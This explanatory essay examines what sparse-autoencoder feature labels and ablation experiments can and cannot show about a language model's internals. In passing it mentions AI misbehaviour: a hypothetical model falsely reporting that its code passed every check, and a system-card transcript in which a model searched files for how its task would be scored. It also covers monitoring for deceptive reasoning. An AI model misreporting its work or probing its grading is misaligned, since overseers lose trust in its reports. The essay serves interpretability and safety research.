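# What correlational feature labels can and cannot tell us about a model's function

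## Features, labels and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal state to study how the network computes its output. Much of the work consists of finding parts of a network, or directions in its internal state, and naming them. Researchers usually choose a name by looking at the inputs that activate the part. If nearly all of those inputs mention a bridge, they call it a bridge feature. They can also remove, replace or amplify the part and see how the output changes. A name based on inputs is a different kind of evidence from a measured effect on outputs, and readers of safety reports on AI systems often see only the name.

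Suppose a company puts a language model through a safety test, and a feature with the label "deception" activates strongly halfway through a transcript. A reader of the test report could take this to mean any of the following:

1. The text at that point is about deception.
2. The model is deceiving someone.
3. The feature is causing the model to deceive.
4. The model aims to deceive.

A feature labelled "deception" can be active when the model is deceiving nobody, for example when it summarises a novel about a con man. When the model really is misleading its user, the feature may track the deception without causing it, and switching the feature off would then leave the false statement in place. The feature may also cause a false statement that serves no aim of the model's. For example, training may have left the model with a habit of reporting that its code passed every check, and that habit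 may depend on this feature. A model that aimed to deceive would find another way to mislead the user if someone blocked the false report. A model could also have that aim before it had written anything false.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for lying, secrecy and power-seeking in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They made a similar distinction, warning that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They added that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, because the same feature might activate when the model explains to a user that its training made it harmless.

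Anthropic describes monitoring of this kind in the system card, or published safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Its researchers listed concepts such as deception and used an automated pipeline to find features that corresponded to each. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a feature's highest value fell in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or was writing fiction in which a character brought it up. People then reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

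In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activated while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored. The search is clear from the transcript alone, and the activation does not establish whether the feature helped cause it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that after a detector signals deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether the signal is a false alarm, and further analysis to explain why the model deceives.

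### From activations to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which each layer changes. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does this by adding its output to the list. After any layer, the list is therefore the token's starting values plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the value that one unit, which researchers often call a neuron, takes while the model processes a given input. For example, a unit might have an activation of 3.1 at the word "bridge" and 0 at the word "the".

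Many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated, at least to a human. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to interpret a model by working out what each neuron responds to. The most common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

A toy case with two neurons and three features shows how features can share neurons. Treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane, and represent the features as three equally spaced directions, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three features, and the second's changes with both B and C, so neither neuron represents a single feature by itself. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be almost at right angles to one another, so they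 interfere only a little. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise where the features do not outnumber the neurons.

If the meaningful units are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and its task is to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, with slightly simplified symbols, the reconstruction is

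$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the model's list of activations at one token, **x̂** is the SAE's approximation of it, **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how active that feature is, and **b** is a constant offset. The encoder is the half of the SAE that computes the feature activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

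The encoder takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results, which gives the first formula.

In the toy case, suppose the encoder's weights for each feature equal the feature's direction and all constants are zero. For the activations (−1, 1.74), the weighted sums are −1 for A, about 2 for B and about −1 for C. The encoder sets negative values to zero, so only B is active. The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74), which recovers both neurons' activations from one active feature.

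Nobody supplies the directions in a real SAE. Training finds them by minimising, over a large body of text, the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises activity so that the SAE uses few features at a time. The number λ sets the strength of the second penalty. Multiplying by the length of **d**ᵢ stops the SAE from evading that penalty by shrinking every feature's activation and lengthening its direction to compensate. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

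An SAE is trained to reconstruct the model's internal state from a few active units. Neither term in its training loss depends on the model's output, or on how the rest of the model uses those units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes SAEs as a correlational method. The word "feature" can hide this because its usage varies. Templeton and colleagues call every unit in the SAE's hidden layer a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. By that definition, an SAE unit is a feature only if it meets both conditions.

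### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. A researcher can name a few dozen by reading examples, but there can be millions, so researchers use another language model to name them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this for single neurons, before SAEs were widely used. They had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and OpenAI released explanations and scores for every GPT-2 neuron. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a similar open pipeline for SAE features.

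Paulo and colleagues first ran models over a sample of ten million tokens, mostly in the style of web pages, and recorded where and how strongly each feature was active. They then picked excerpts for each feature. The simplest choice is to take the excerpts with the highest activations, but they also tried drawing from the whole range of strengths.

A language model (Llama 3.1 70B in this paper) then receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what they have in common. One feature was active on phrases about returning to an earlier level, circling back and being forced to retreat, and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Generating a million labels this way costs about $200.

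The last step is to score the label on other text. Bills and colleagues give a language model the label and a new excerpt, and the model estimates how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. Paulo and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no version, in which a scoring model receives the label and several excerpts and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. For the "return" feature, it should accept a sentence about going back and reject one about frozen pizzas. In another variant, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the scorer judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. A high score means that someone who knew the label could predict where the feature activates. Labels vary a good deal in how well they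 support such predictions.

Features are labelled before any safety test. The label "deception" describes what a set of excerpts from ordinary text had in common, and those excerpts can differ from what the word suggests to a reader worried about AI. Templeton and colleagues report a feature for "treacherous turns", a phrase from writing on AI risk for a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. The excerpts that activate it most include a complaint about online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate, and a warning that prosecutors can go back on a promise after a confession.

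Some labels are produced in other ways. In the monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, the pipeline started with a concept, built pairs of contrasting texts, and searched for features that distinguished them. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, has no fixed set of features. It takes the model's activations at a single token and describes them in words, whereas an SAE label applies to a feature every time it is active. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used this tool to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model had written.

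*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two claims that any such description can make at once. The observational claim is that a neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. The causal claim is that the neuron mediates the concept, so that changing its activation changes what the model does with the concept. The scoring methods above test the observational claim. Paulo and colleagues also propose a score based on how the model's writing changes when they intervene on a feature, which bears on the causal claim.

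### Ablation, patching and steering

To test a causal claim, researchers run the model on an input, record some measure of its output, run it again with one component held at a different value, and compare. Mueller and colleagues write the effect as

$$\text{effect} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x)$$

where *x* is the input, *V* the component, *v* the value that it takes when nobody interferes, *v*′ the value that the researcher imposes, and *m* the measure. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and let *m* be the probability that the model gives to "Paris". If that probability is 0.9 in the normal run and 0.3 with the component altered, the effect is 0.6. The main methods differ in where *v*′ comes from.

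**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets the component's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely. To ablate a single SAE feature, the researcher subtracts its contribution, *f*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ, from the model's activations and lets the run continue.

**Activation patching** replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another input, chosen to contrast with the first. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", saves the component's activation, inserts it into the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". An ablation that takes its replacement value from another input is mechanically the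 same operation, but its purpose is to remove information rather than to insert particular information.

**Steering** adds or amplifies a feature's direction while the model runs. A researcher might add a direction for Rome at every token while the model plans a holiday, and check whether Rome appears in the plan. Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping a feature, which means holding it at a fixed value, such as five times the highest activation they had observed for it.

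A researcher could ablate the "deception" feature in the flagged transcript and see whether the false statement disappears. She could patch in its activation from a matching transcript in which the model has nothing to hide. Or she could amplify it in an innocent conversation and see whether the model starts to mislead. Ablating tests whether the lie depended on the feature, and amplifying tests whether more of the feature is enough to produce a lie. Researchers often distinguish between information that is encoded, meaning someone can read it from an activation, and information that is used, meaning the model's output depends on it there. Even clear evidence that the output depends on a feature is not enough to establish the feature's function, meaning what it contributes when the model runs normally.

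Neuropsychologists faced the same problem much earlier when they studied damaged brains. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had been able to say little beyond the syllable "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and linked that region to speech. Neuropsychologists infer what healthy tissue did from what a patient loses after an injury, and they have argued ever since about when this inference is sound and which patterns of loss across patients would support it. A stroke seldom destroys exactly one functional part, and researchers cannot restore the tissue and repeat the test. Geiger and colleagues compare interpretability to the study of the human mind in cognitive science. The large difference they point to is that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network with perfect precision. For example, researchers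 can remove the same component on a thousand inputs and restore it after each one.

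## What a label predicts about a feature's inputs and effects

A reader can take the label "bridges" to predict both which inputs activate the feature (an observational claim) and how the feature affects the output (a causal claim). Most pipelines generate labels from inputs alone, so the prediction about effects assumes that the model uses a feature for the same thing that activates it. Researchers have tested both predictions and found that labels are often less accurate than their scores suggest.

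### How a high score can hide a wrong label

A label can cover text that leaves the feature inactive, and it can leave out text that activates it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues measure these errors separately:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that fit the label}}$$

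$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that activate the neuron}}$$

They give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the fitting test inputs contain each year, the label's precision is 0.5. It could still get a perfect score from the method of Bills and colleagues, which tests a label on ten excerpts. Five contain the neuron's highest activations and five come from a random draw. The top five all contain "2000", and the label predicts those correctly. Only an excerpt with "2001" in it can expose the mistake, and it would have to turn up among the random five. If a share *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

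$$1-(1-p)^5$$

The chance of finding the error is 41 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent, 4.9 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and 0.5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. In the last case, the wrong label would pass the test 199 times out of 200, and a tester would need about 3,000 random excerpts for a 95 per cent chance of finding the error.

Omissions are just as hard to catch. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an SAE feature activates in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts. At that rate, a sample of five random excerpts includes an activating one about once in 2,000 draws. The random half of the test therefore mostly confirms that the feature is inactive on unrelated text, which almost any specific label would predict.

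Labels also tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top excerpts were concise and specific, but less accurate on text that activated the feature weakly. Labels written from excerpts across the whole activation range did better on weak activations, but some were too broad to be informative. In an early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels scored significantly lower on random excerpts alone than on a mixture of top and random excerpts.

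Huang and colleagues audited the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 of some 300,000 labels had a score of at least 0.8, and they randomly chose 300 of those to test. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label.

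Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average over a third of the inputs that fit a label did not activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit its label. The labels did carry some information, because the real pairs of labels and neurons scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while random pairs scored zero. But the original score did not indicate which of the 300 labels were better. Its correlation with the combined measure was −0.1, although every original score was above 0.8, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

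A neuron labeled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days of the week that had no "on" before them. Another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded similarly to "major" and "drastic". A "deception" feature that behaved this way would respond about as strongly to scrupulous honesty as to lies. The researchers manually examined 100 labels with omissions, and at least six omitted the fact that the neuron also responded to the opposite of the named concept.

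Other labels are hard to test because it is unclear exactly what they predict. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". One of its labels is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which does not specify whether a sentence about mozzarella counts.

These figures are for single, often polysemantic neurons in an old model. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, but the arithmetic of rare errors applies to both. One remedy is to choose test excerpts that are likely to expose errors in the label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, includes tests with hard negatives in the evidence a description needs. A hard negative is an excerpt that resembles the activating ones but should leave the feature inactive if the label is right. For the "small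 or minor changes" neuron, a sentence about a major change is a hard negative, unlike a sentence about the weather.

### The same content in another language

A label written from English excerpts can be accurate for English but fail on other text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so a tester can change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions that native speakers had checked.

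Karne used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Karne first selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, which means they respond to something more than English words. Karne then kept the features whose labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, described subject matter. If such a label correctly describes the feature's inputs, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it was inactive.

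| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

When a sentence was reworded in English, the feature became inactive in 7 to 15 per cent of cases. At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English, and misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three of the four forms of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic form. Misses were most common in Serbian Cyrillic, which is probably the rarest of the four forms in the model's training text. This suggests that features activate most reliably on the kinds of text the model has seen most.

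The comparison with English and Russian is somewhat unfair to Serbian because Karne chose features that were already active in those two languages. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier but not at that token counts as a miss. When one feature is inactive, a more general one may be active in its place.

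Even so, the result matters for anyone who uses labels to monitor a model. A manual check found the labels largely accurate on the excerpts that activated their features most, but a user can't tell from the label "Olympic athletes" that the feature is less reliable in Cyrillic. A feature for violent content could have the same gap.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A high label score could also reflect the structure of language, regardless of what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of these models with their weights replaced by random numbers. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE with the pipeline of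 Paulo and colleagues.

The label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new set of random numbers at the input, so the network received different numbers for "bridge" each time it appeared. Label scores then fell close to chance.

A randomised network cannot write a sentence, but it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, and a label such as "the word 'bridge'" is then true. Features in the randomised networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that an average label score cannot show whether SAEs have found anything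 the network learned in training, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of that kind.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the features' directions at random values in one version, let the directions move only slightly from a random start in another, and fixed the encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate each feature, in a third. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, so this intervention test did not distinguish the trained SAEs from the randomised ones either.

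The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. If real models are similar, an SAE can reconstruct a model's internal state fairly well and still lack a feature for most of the rarer concepts, however good its labels are.

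*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares findings of this kind to a well-known 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Signals in parts of its brain seemed to track the photographs because the neuroscientists had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar artefact by randomising the weights of BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations with better than chance accuracy. The researchers recommend also running every interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network and counting a finding only if it goes beyond what the copy produces, which they call a very low bar.

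### A perfect label on an unused copy

A feature can also have a flawless label in a network that works, and do nothing. Take a tiny network that reads one word and has two hidden units, A and B. The input *x* is 1 if the word is "bridge" and 0 otherwise. Both units copy the input, and the output *y* depends on A alone:

$$A = x, \qquad B = x, \qquad y = 2A + 0 \cdot B$$

The label "the word 'bridge'" has perfect precision and recall for B, so anyone who knew the label could predict B's activation on every input. The table shows the effect of changing the units when the word is "bridge".

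| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B set to 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating or amplifying B has no effect. B's activation still correlates perfectly with the output, because both follow *x*. A and B take the same value on every input, so further study of the inputs can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to read the outgoing weights or change the activations and observe the output.

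An outgoing weight of exactly zero is unlikely in a large model, because later layers read from the whole internal state and few directions in it will have no effect on them. A more realistic concern is that a feature's effect is too small to matter or has little to do with its label.

### Swapping neurons chosen by their labels

The second half of the 2023 audit tested the prediction about effects. Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years", and the researcher replaces its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a form that matters for this task.

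For the experiments they chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and two tasks for each. The model had to convert miles to kilometres, for example, or put a verb into the past tense, or name a country's capital. They swapped whole groups of neurons at once, from 1 per cent of a layer up to all of it, and counted how often the model gave the answer that belonged to the other input. The groups came from three selection methods:

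- at random
- by label, starting with the neurons whose labels had the highest scores for the concept
- by measured correlation, starting with the neurons that were most active on words that fit the concept and least active on other words in the test inputs

Selecting neurons by label did about as well as selecting them at random on most tasks. Labels about numbers did better than random selection, but far worse than measured correlation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

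This result is not evidence against correlation in general, because the selection method that worked was itself correlational. Labels and measured correlations both start from records of when neurons activate. Much of the useful information seems to have been lost when GPT-4 turned a handful of excerpts into a phrase, as the labels' low precision and recall also suggest. The comparison slightly favored the correlations, because they came from the test inputs for each task, while the labels came from general text. A researcher who wants to know which neurons matter for a task would still do better to measure their activations on that task than to search a list of labels. However, measured correlation can't show whether the model uses a neuron, since it would rank the unused copy B as highly as A.

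### Features that respond to one thing and promote another

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) later studied the same question for SAE features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They tested each label separately on the feature's inputs and on its effects. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient because even a small difference is enough to pass.

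For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model received the label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set written while the labelled feature was amplified. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

They compared three ways of writing labels. The usual way describes the inputs that activate a feature most. The second multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn its internal state into a score for every word in its vocabulary. A language model then summarises the highest-scoring words. The third amplifies the feature and summarises the words that become more or less likely.

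The table shows how often the judge picked the right texts for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B. The right-hand column corrects for lucky guesses by assuming that the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses among the three.

| Source of the label | Judge correct (%) | Recognised, after adjusting for guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate the feature | 49.2 | 24 |
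| Words that the feature's direction favours | 56.5 | 35 |
| Words that change when the feature is amplified | 54.9 | 32 |

Input-based labels beat chance, so they carry some information about effects, but by this estimate they identified the effect for only about a quarter of features. Labels written from outputs did better on this test and usually worse on the input test. Combining the sources improved the Gemma-2 results on both tests by 6 to 10 per cent over the best single method. Even the best labels often failed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, and a failure can mean that the amplified text was incoherent or that the judge missed the connection.

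One of their features is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. This fits the feature's inputs, because people write of trade wars and bidding wars, and the feature seems to promote the word "war" where the topic is commercial rivalry. Either label alone could mislead a safety reviewer, who would not expect talk of war from a feature labeled "business competition" and might be alarmed to see one labeled "war" active on a report on supermarket prices.

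The researchers also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they described different but complementary aspects, as with the business and war feature. For another 23 per cent, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13 per cent the two had no clear relation. The researchers included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower across all features.

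Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this mismatch into two scores for each feature. They start from the 20 words that the feature's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and see how far the model moves towards the listed words:

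$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for the highest-ranked listed word, *r* is that word's rank among all possible next tokens, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes one of the listed words almost certain to come next.

Of 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features with high input scores were mostly in the early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer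 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

A feature with an input score of 0 still activates, but on different words from the ones it promotes. Paulo and colleagues describe a similar feature that makes a model write words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and those places are hard to describe in a phrase. They also found a slight negative correlation between how well labels predicted inputs and how well they predicted the effects of intervening. A pipeline that discards features with poor input scores will therefore tend to lose some of those whose effects are easiest to describe.

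Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold. In their experiments, the number of on-topic words in steered text roughly doubled, but they counted the same words they had used to compute the output score. AxBench, a steering benchmark on which a language model grades the text, is a fairer test. The largest gains there come from comparisons with lower scores that other researchers had published. Compared with their own run without the filter, filtering raised scores from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These gains are still worthwhile, since the filter needs only one run of the model per feature.

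### Choosing features by statistics

If labels lose so much information, researchers could instead choose features by their activation statistics, as many steering methods do. These methods record activations on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, score every feature by how much its activation differs between the two, and amplify or suppress the features with the highest scores.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four such scores and found them useful but far from ideal. In Llama-2-7B, steering with the features that differed most in average activation raised the success rate on a detoxification task from 63 to 81 per cent. Adding lower-ranked features soon stopped helping and sometimes hurt. The researchers then combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. They made 32 such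 sets, and some beat the top 100. This shows that better sets exist, but not that random choice is better on average, because one would expect a few of 32 draws to do well by chance.

A statistic can also pick out a feature for the wrong reason. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found many features that predict when two Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong. But a feature might predict errors because it responds to the letter of the correct option or the layout of the prompt, and the model may do worse with some letters or layouts. The researchers reordered the options and varied the prompts, then discarded features that tracked these details or general properties of the text.

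They then intervened on 55 of the remaining features, one at a time, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct letter and the highest-scoring wrong letter. Changing these features on the question or the options moved the gap more than changing random active features did. It also corrected more wrong answers, though corrections were rare. A feature that favoured the correct answer under one prompt or option order could favour a wrong answer under another. These reversals are hard to reconcile with features that represent "the model is making a mistake", the label their statistics would have suggested.

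Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method for finding features linked to hallucination, and 95.5 per cent of the features it selected failed their screen for such artefacts. The screen ranks features against one another on four checks and rejects any feature in the top fifth on any of them. If the checks were independent, about 59 per cent of all features would fail, which is still well below the rate for the hallucination features.

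### Labels as leads

The best argument for labels is that they take little compute to search and researchers can then test the features they find. Suppose an SAE has a million features and a researcher wants to find those behind a certain behaviour. Ablating each one on a thousand inputs would take a billion runs of the model. If searching the labels narrows these to 50 candidates, testing them takes only 50,000 runs. The search is worthwhile even if most of the candidates turn out to be wrong. Even Huang and colleagues, whose results are among the worst for labels, say that labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses.

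The strength of this defence depends on how much better the shortlist is than a random draw. For GPT-2 XL neurons, it mostly was not better. For SAE features, the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it is somewhat better. The defence is much weaker when a search finds nothing, because a feature that matters may have a label that never mentions the concept, as with the business competition feature, or the SAE may have no feature for the concept. So a researcher who searches for "deception" and finds no active feature has learned little about whether the model is deceiving anyone.

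Some uses of labels need no claim about a feature's effects on the model. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Movva and colleagues in which an SAE feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted how much readers would engage with a news story. Another, for food safety problems, predicted low restaurant ratings. Researchers can check these hypotheses about headlines and reviews by reading the texts, whether or not any language model uses the features. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, similarly presents its labels as short aids to the reader, "not as definitive names for model circuits".

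When a feature's effect matters, the obvious solution is to describe it directly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two output-based methods, which both take less compute than searching a large corpus for activating excerpts. These methods can also find features that the usual pipeline misses. The researchers took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no text in its sample had activated them, and wrote prompts based on the words that each feature promoted. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the model's running internal state, but only 9 per cent of those in another part of the model. In most of the successful cases, a single well-chosen word was enough.

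Output-based labels also have gaps. They describe a feature using the model's vocabulary, so they suit a feature that promotes "hair" better than one that tracks position in a sentence. The method based on a feature's direction shows, without intervening on the model, which words the feature would promote if its contribution went straight to the output. But a feature in an early layer may affect the output mainly through the layers in between. The method based on amplification measures an effect, but usually at strengths the feature may never reach by itself, and the effect can change with the strength.

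## What removing a component shows about what it does

Since a label can be right about a feature's inputs and wrong about its effects, researchers often remove a component to find out what it does. The usual argument from the result runs like this:

1. A researcher removed component C.
2. The model then failed at behaviour B.
3. So B depends on C.
4. So C performs B.

People tend to conclude that a component is responsible for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior fail, and that it has nothing to do with the behavior if the behavior survives. Neuropsychologists have drawn both kinds of conclusion from brain damage. Neither follows without further evidence, and the first difficulty is defining what counts as removing a component.

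### What to put in the component's place

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measure an ablation by the change in the model's logit for a token, meaning its raw score before it converts scores into probabilities:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \text{logit}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{logit}_{\text{normal}}$$

If the score for "Paris" is 12 in the normal run and 9 after the ablation, the effect is −3.

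The effect of removing a component depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation tests what happens if the component adds nothing. Mean ablation tests what happens if it adds its average output, which carries no information about the current input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input, so it tests what happens if the component responds to the wrong text.

The answers can differ widely. For example, suppose a component's activation is 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. Later layers subtract 10 and output "is" if the result is negative and "are" if it is positive.

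| Replacement | Result after subtracting 10 | Singular sentences | Plural sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 or +1 | Right | Right |
| Zero | −10 | Right | Wrong |
| Mean (10) | 0 | No preference | No preference |
| Resampled (9 or 11) | −1 or +1 | Right half the time | Right half the time |

The component distinguishes singulars from plurals, but a researcher who replaced its output with zero would conclude that it handles only plurals. With the output at zero, the later layers receive −10, which is ten times as strong as any signal they normally get. That signal happens to favour "is", so the zero itself causes the errors on plurals.

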